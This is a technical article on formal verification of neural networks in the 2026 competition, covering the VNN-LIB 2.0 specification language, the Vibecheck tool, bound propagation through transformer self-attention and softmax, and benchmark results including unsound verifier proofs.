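ML4ACOPF is one of several benchmarks whose networks contain parts of the specification. In LinearizeNN, for example, tools check whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation of itself. This property relates the output to the input, so the proposers added a skip connection that copies the input to the output and a layer that computes the approximation. In such cases, the tools verify a different file from the one that would be deployed.

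*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the specification language that removes much of the need for this. A specification now begins by declaring one or more networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and can also name values inside a network. To specify that raising a certain input never lowers the output, someone previously had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Now the specification declares the network twice, marks the second copy as equal to the first, and states the condition directly. The marking lets a tool reuse the bounds it computes for one copy on the other. A similar marking covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

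The new language's arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication, the same operations as in the first version, as Roy and colleagues note. The products in ML4ACOPF's power formula could therefore move into the specification, but the sines, cosines and sigmoids would have to stay in the network. Moving an operation does not make it easier to bound, and the tool has to assemble the combined graph itself. Agate, a 2026 entrant, does this explicitly by turning the network and specification into a single model.

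All 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 came in both versions of the language, and four extended-track benchmarks came only in the new version. One of those four is a nonlinear benchmark on adaptive cruise control, with one network and 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues don't describe its properties, but a rule about safe braking distance, for example, would need the square of the speed. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, Vibecheck and PyRAT 49 each, n2v 39 and NNV 19.

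α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which covers all 50 instances, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Each of these two tools must therefore have found a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. No tool lost points, probably because under the 2026 tolerance rule a near-miss counterexample earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

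### Vibecheck and the cost of broad support

Every operation in a graph needs its own bounding rule, and a tool that lacks one of them usually cannot process the network. Supporting many architectures therefore takes a lot of programming, which used to favour large, long-established teams. That advantage may be shrinking, since Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in only two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak describes the work in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding".

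Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN in both tracks, scoring 2278.6 points to 2344.0 in the regular track and 574 to 600 in the extended track. They were the only two tools to score on all 30 benchmarks. nnenum, the Stony Brook group's older tool, finished 11th in the regular track with 489.3 points, even though Wehbe and Bak also worked on its 2026 entry.

The result is better evidence of how much effort it takes to implement known methods than of how much it takes to invent new ones. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and slope tuning in the style of α-CROWN, all of which others had published. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards as "maybe new". Bak also had years of experience with nnenum and with organising the competition. Most of the benchmarks were public from earlier years, so the developers could check the code against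 known results as they went.

No errors that produce false proofs came to light in Vibecheck in 2026, despite how quickly its code was written. It had no incorrect results in the regular track, where α,β-CROWN had one. It also solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances and scored highest on SoundnessBench, but both benchmarks use only ReLU networks, so they do not test its rules for products, sines or sigmoids.

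## Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the tokens, and then a small fully connected network processes each token separately. Both steps have skip connections around them, as in a ResNet. After the last layer, a linear map computes the class scores. Verifiers can handle most of these operations with the methods described so far, but attention also multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the image.

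### Self-attention step by step

From each token, fixed matrices compute three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention score of token i for token j is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of a query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The output for token i is the weighted average pᵢ₁v₁ + … + pᵢₙvₙ.

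In a fully connected layer the weights are fixed, so linear bounds pass through it without loss. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input image, so each score is a sum of d products of two varying quantities. The four planes used for ML4ACOPF bound each product, but their errors add up. If d = 16 and every factor lies in [−1, 1], then at the point where all factors are zero, the planes only bound the sum between −16 and 16. After division by √16, the score is bounded between −4 and 4, although its true value there is 0.

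The exponential magnifies this error. A chord bounds the exponential from above and a tangent bounds it from below. On a range [−r, r], with the tangent at zero, the gap between the two lines at the midpoint is cosh r − 1. Widening the range fourfold, from r = 1 to r = 4, increases this gap almost fiftyfold, from 0.54 to 26.3.

The division in softmax also loosens the bounds. If two tokens have scores s₁ and s₂ in [−1, 1], the weight p₁ lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A tool that stores only ranges puts exp(s₁) between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum of the exponentials between 0.74 and 5.44. Its upper bound for p₁ is therefore 2.72/0.74, or about 3.7, although the weight cannot exceed 1. As in the residual block, the bound is loose because the tool treats two occurrences of the same quantity, here exp(s₁), as independent. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) removes the repetition and gives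 the exact range.

A tool can also lose precision in the weighted average if it ignores that the attention weights add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 5, the output is exactly 5, but a tool that lets each weight vary separately between 0.12 and 0.88 computes a range of 1.2 to 8.8. Linear relaxations preserve some of these relations, so real errors are smaller than in these examples, but they still compound from layer to layer, as in a deep ResNet.

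### Bounds for products and for softmax

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers and applied it to networks that classify the sentiment of a text. For each product, it looked for the planes that leave the least volume between the upper and lower bounds. Two lower planes are equally good, as are two upper planes, and these are the four planes already described.

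Which of the two is better for the final bound depends on the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues therefore let GenBaB mix them. With both factors in [−1, 1], the lower bound becomes

xy ≥ (1 − 2α)(x + y) − 1,

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The verifier tunes α by gradient steps, as it does for the slope of a ReLU's lower line.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on the softmax. Because these bounds are curved, they can follow the function more closely than linear bounds can. Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the paper, also belong to Marabou's team.

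Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with this method on three networks with a single attention layer, using 500 pictures of handwritten digits and a radius of 0.02. GenBaB verified more images on all three: 450 against 406 on the smallest, 455 against 358 on the middle one and 232 against 206 on the largest. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN verified only 176 on the largest network, fewer than the softmax bounds did. An attack failed on 482 of the 500 images for that network, and GenBaB left 250 of those 482 unverified.

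### What splitting adds on whole transformers

The same researchers trained four small ViTs on CIFAR-10. They used the same filter, radius and time limit as for their sigmoid and tanh networks on that dataset. A head in the table is one copy of the attention computation, and a layer runs several in parallel with different matrices. DeepT is a verifier built specifically for transformers, and it does not use branch and bound.

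| Images verified | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN, no splitting | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Splitting ReLUs only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Upper limit | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

Splitting raised the number of verified images from 22 to 242 of 300, a far larger gain than on the sigmoid and tanh networks. Almost all of the gain came from the ReLUs in the fully connected parts. Splitting only those verified 235 images, and also splitting the inputs of products, exponentials and divisions added seven. For this extra splitting, GenBaB has to prepare tables of split points. A table takes up 4 MB for a function of one variable and 800 MB for a product, and filling the tables for a ViT took more than 12 minutes.

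The small radius may explain why the ReLUs matter so much. If both factors of a product vary by r around their centres, the upper and lower planes are 2r² apart in the middle. For a ReLU whose input runs from −r to r, the gap between the bounds at zero is r/2. The product therefore has the larger gap at r = 1 (2 against 0.5) but the smaller one at r = 0.1 (0.02 against 0.05). If this explanation is right, the attention operations should become the main obstacle at larger radii or in deeper networks, where the ranges are wider.

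### The competition benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team based the 2023 benchmark *vit* on this research. It contains two CIFAR-10 networks, which the team kept small because transformers are hard to verify. The first has two layers and splits each 32×32 image into four patches, while the second has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, and Brix and colleagues report that they have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

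A standard ViT-Base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 196 patches. It has 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as either competition network. The difference is even larger for attention scores, since each head in each layer computes one for every pair of patches. The two competition networks compute 96 and 2,304 scores per picture, while ViT-Base computes 5.5 million.

The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each token by its own standard deviation, which depends on the picture and so requires squares, a square root and another division. Batch normalisation uses statistics fixed after training, so the verifier can treat it as a linear operation.

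The two networks correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unchanged test images. Both were trained mainly on adversarial examples. The second network's training also included a loss based on provable interval bounds, but with a weight of only 0.01, far less than for the 2022 ResNets.

Each network has 100 instances, with a radius of 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds. As with the ResNets, the team removed the images that plain CROWN could easily verify. It also removed those on which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Unlike in the current CIFAR-100 benchmark, it did not deliberately keep any instances with known counterexamples.

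The table shows how many of the 200 properties each tool reported as proved in the benchmark's first year and in 2026. No tool found a counterexample in either year.

| Reported as proved | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 200 (soundness fault found later) | – |
| ACT | – | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 79 | 123 |
| Vibecheck | – | 111 |
| PyRAT | – | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 63 |
| n2v | – | 20 |

Support for transformers has spread: two tools had results on this benchmark in 2023, and six did in 2026. α,β-CROWN's count rose by more than half under the same time limit. NNV and SuperSimple also entered in 2026 but do not appear in the results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance. SuperSimple does no splitting and ran on slower hardware, so its absence is consistent with the experiment above.

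### Two perfect scores

After the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou was unsound on this benchmark, so its 200 proofs there are unreliable. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou first computed DeepPoly-style bounds and then passed the constraints, including the negated property, to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Gurobi could report no solution, which Marabou counts as a proof, even for problems where the team expected a counterexample to exist.

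The published ranking still includes these points. Marabou placed second with 594.1 points overall, but would have come fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT, without the 100 it earned on ViT.

ACT received no penalty for its 200 proofs in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues do not question them. The result is still surprising because ACT proved 77 more properties than α,β-CROWN on the transformers, but little more than a quarter as many on the CIFAR-100 ResNets. In describing ACT, its team mentions branch and bound and several search strategies, but no technique specific to attention.

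ACT's record elsewhere is mixed. It gave ten wrong answers in the regular track. Three were on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, where it reported violations of properties that other tools proved. The other seven were on dist_shift, where other tools found counterexamples to eight of the 72 properties. ACT found a counterexample to one of those eight and got the other seven wrong. The results don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so the seven wrong answers could be either. ACT made no mistakes on SAT ReLU, where the right answers are known in advance, but it settled only 51 of the 100 instances. It also includes a check for unsoundness that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values with the computed bounds.

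The benchmark cannot settle the matter, because the filter removed images with easily found counterexamples. A program that always answered "verified" could therefore score 200 here, much as CGDTest benefited from blanket answers on the 2022 ResNets. All 200 properties may also be true, in which case every "verified" is correct even if the tool's reasoning is faulty. The α,β-CROWN team has since warned in the benchmark's description that it may not reveal unsound tools.

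Because α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs were measured against ACT's 200, they earned only 61.5 points. Over the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN fell 56 points short of the maximum, and it lost 38.5 of those points on the ViT benchmark. The ranking would have been the same without ACT's ViT points.

### Planting counterexamples

A better test needs false properties whose counterexamples are known to the organisers but hard for an attack to find. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers: A Soundness Benchmark with Hidden Counterexamples* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to contain such counterexamples. If a verifier reports one of these properties as proved, the planted counterexample immediately shows that the result is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers, and its networks include ViTs.

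The competition's version, SoundnessBench, has no transformers. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has 60 instances on one simple feedforward network and one small residual network. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of them and got one wrong, Vibecheck settled 53 without an error, and NeuralSAT settled 27 but gave eight wrong answers. So even widely used tools make mistakes on networks much simpler than a transformer when counterexamples are well hidden. ACT did not enter, and a good result would have been little evidence about its rules for attention.

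### Transformers with few varying inputs

The *cGAN* benchmark, from Stony Brook University, also includes vision transformers, and its networks are much larger, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. In each network, a generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A discriminator then estimates the distance from the image. The specification lets the five inputs vary slightly and requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance.

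In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 cGAN instances, PyRAT solved 19 and NeuralSAT solved 16. Having only five inputs helps a great deal. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 smaller problems for cGAN, but 2³⁰⁷² for the ViT benchmark, where every colour value of every pixel may change. The average time limit is also longer for cGAN, at about 17 minutes compared with 100 seconds for ViT.

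These results are weaker evidence about transformers than the benchmark's description suggests, because some of its networks are purely convolutional and Ladner and colleagues do not report results by architecture. In 2023, α,β-CROWN settled all 21 instances, proving eight properties and finding counterexamples to the other 13. nnenum, a ReLU tool, proved six of the same eight properties, so probably at most two of the proofs involved attention.

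The competition's overview lists a vision transformer among the components of the LinearizeNN benchmark. However, nnenum and Bright both solved all 60 instances in 2026, and Bright's team describes it as supporting only ReLU networks, so the networks in use probably contain no attention.

### Towards larger models

The competition uses language models only outside the networks that tools verify. In the *safeNLP* benchmark, Sentence-BERT, a transformer, turns questions to a chatbot into lists of numbers. The tools verify a classifier with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, which must, for example, recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. To build a specification, the proposers generate reworded versions of a sentence, run them through the language model and draw the smallest box around the results. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances in 2026.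 A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model.

NeuralSAT's developers have begun to work directly on language models. Their *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) is a step towards an abstract domain (a way of representing sets of possible values) for verifying large GPT models.
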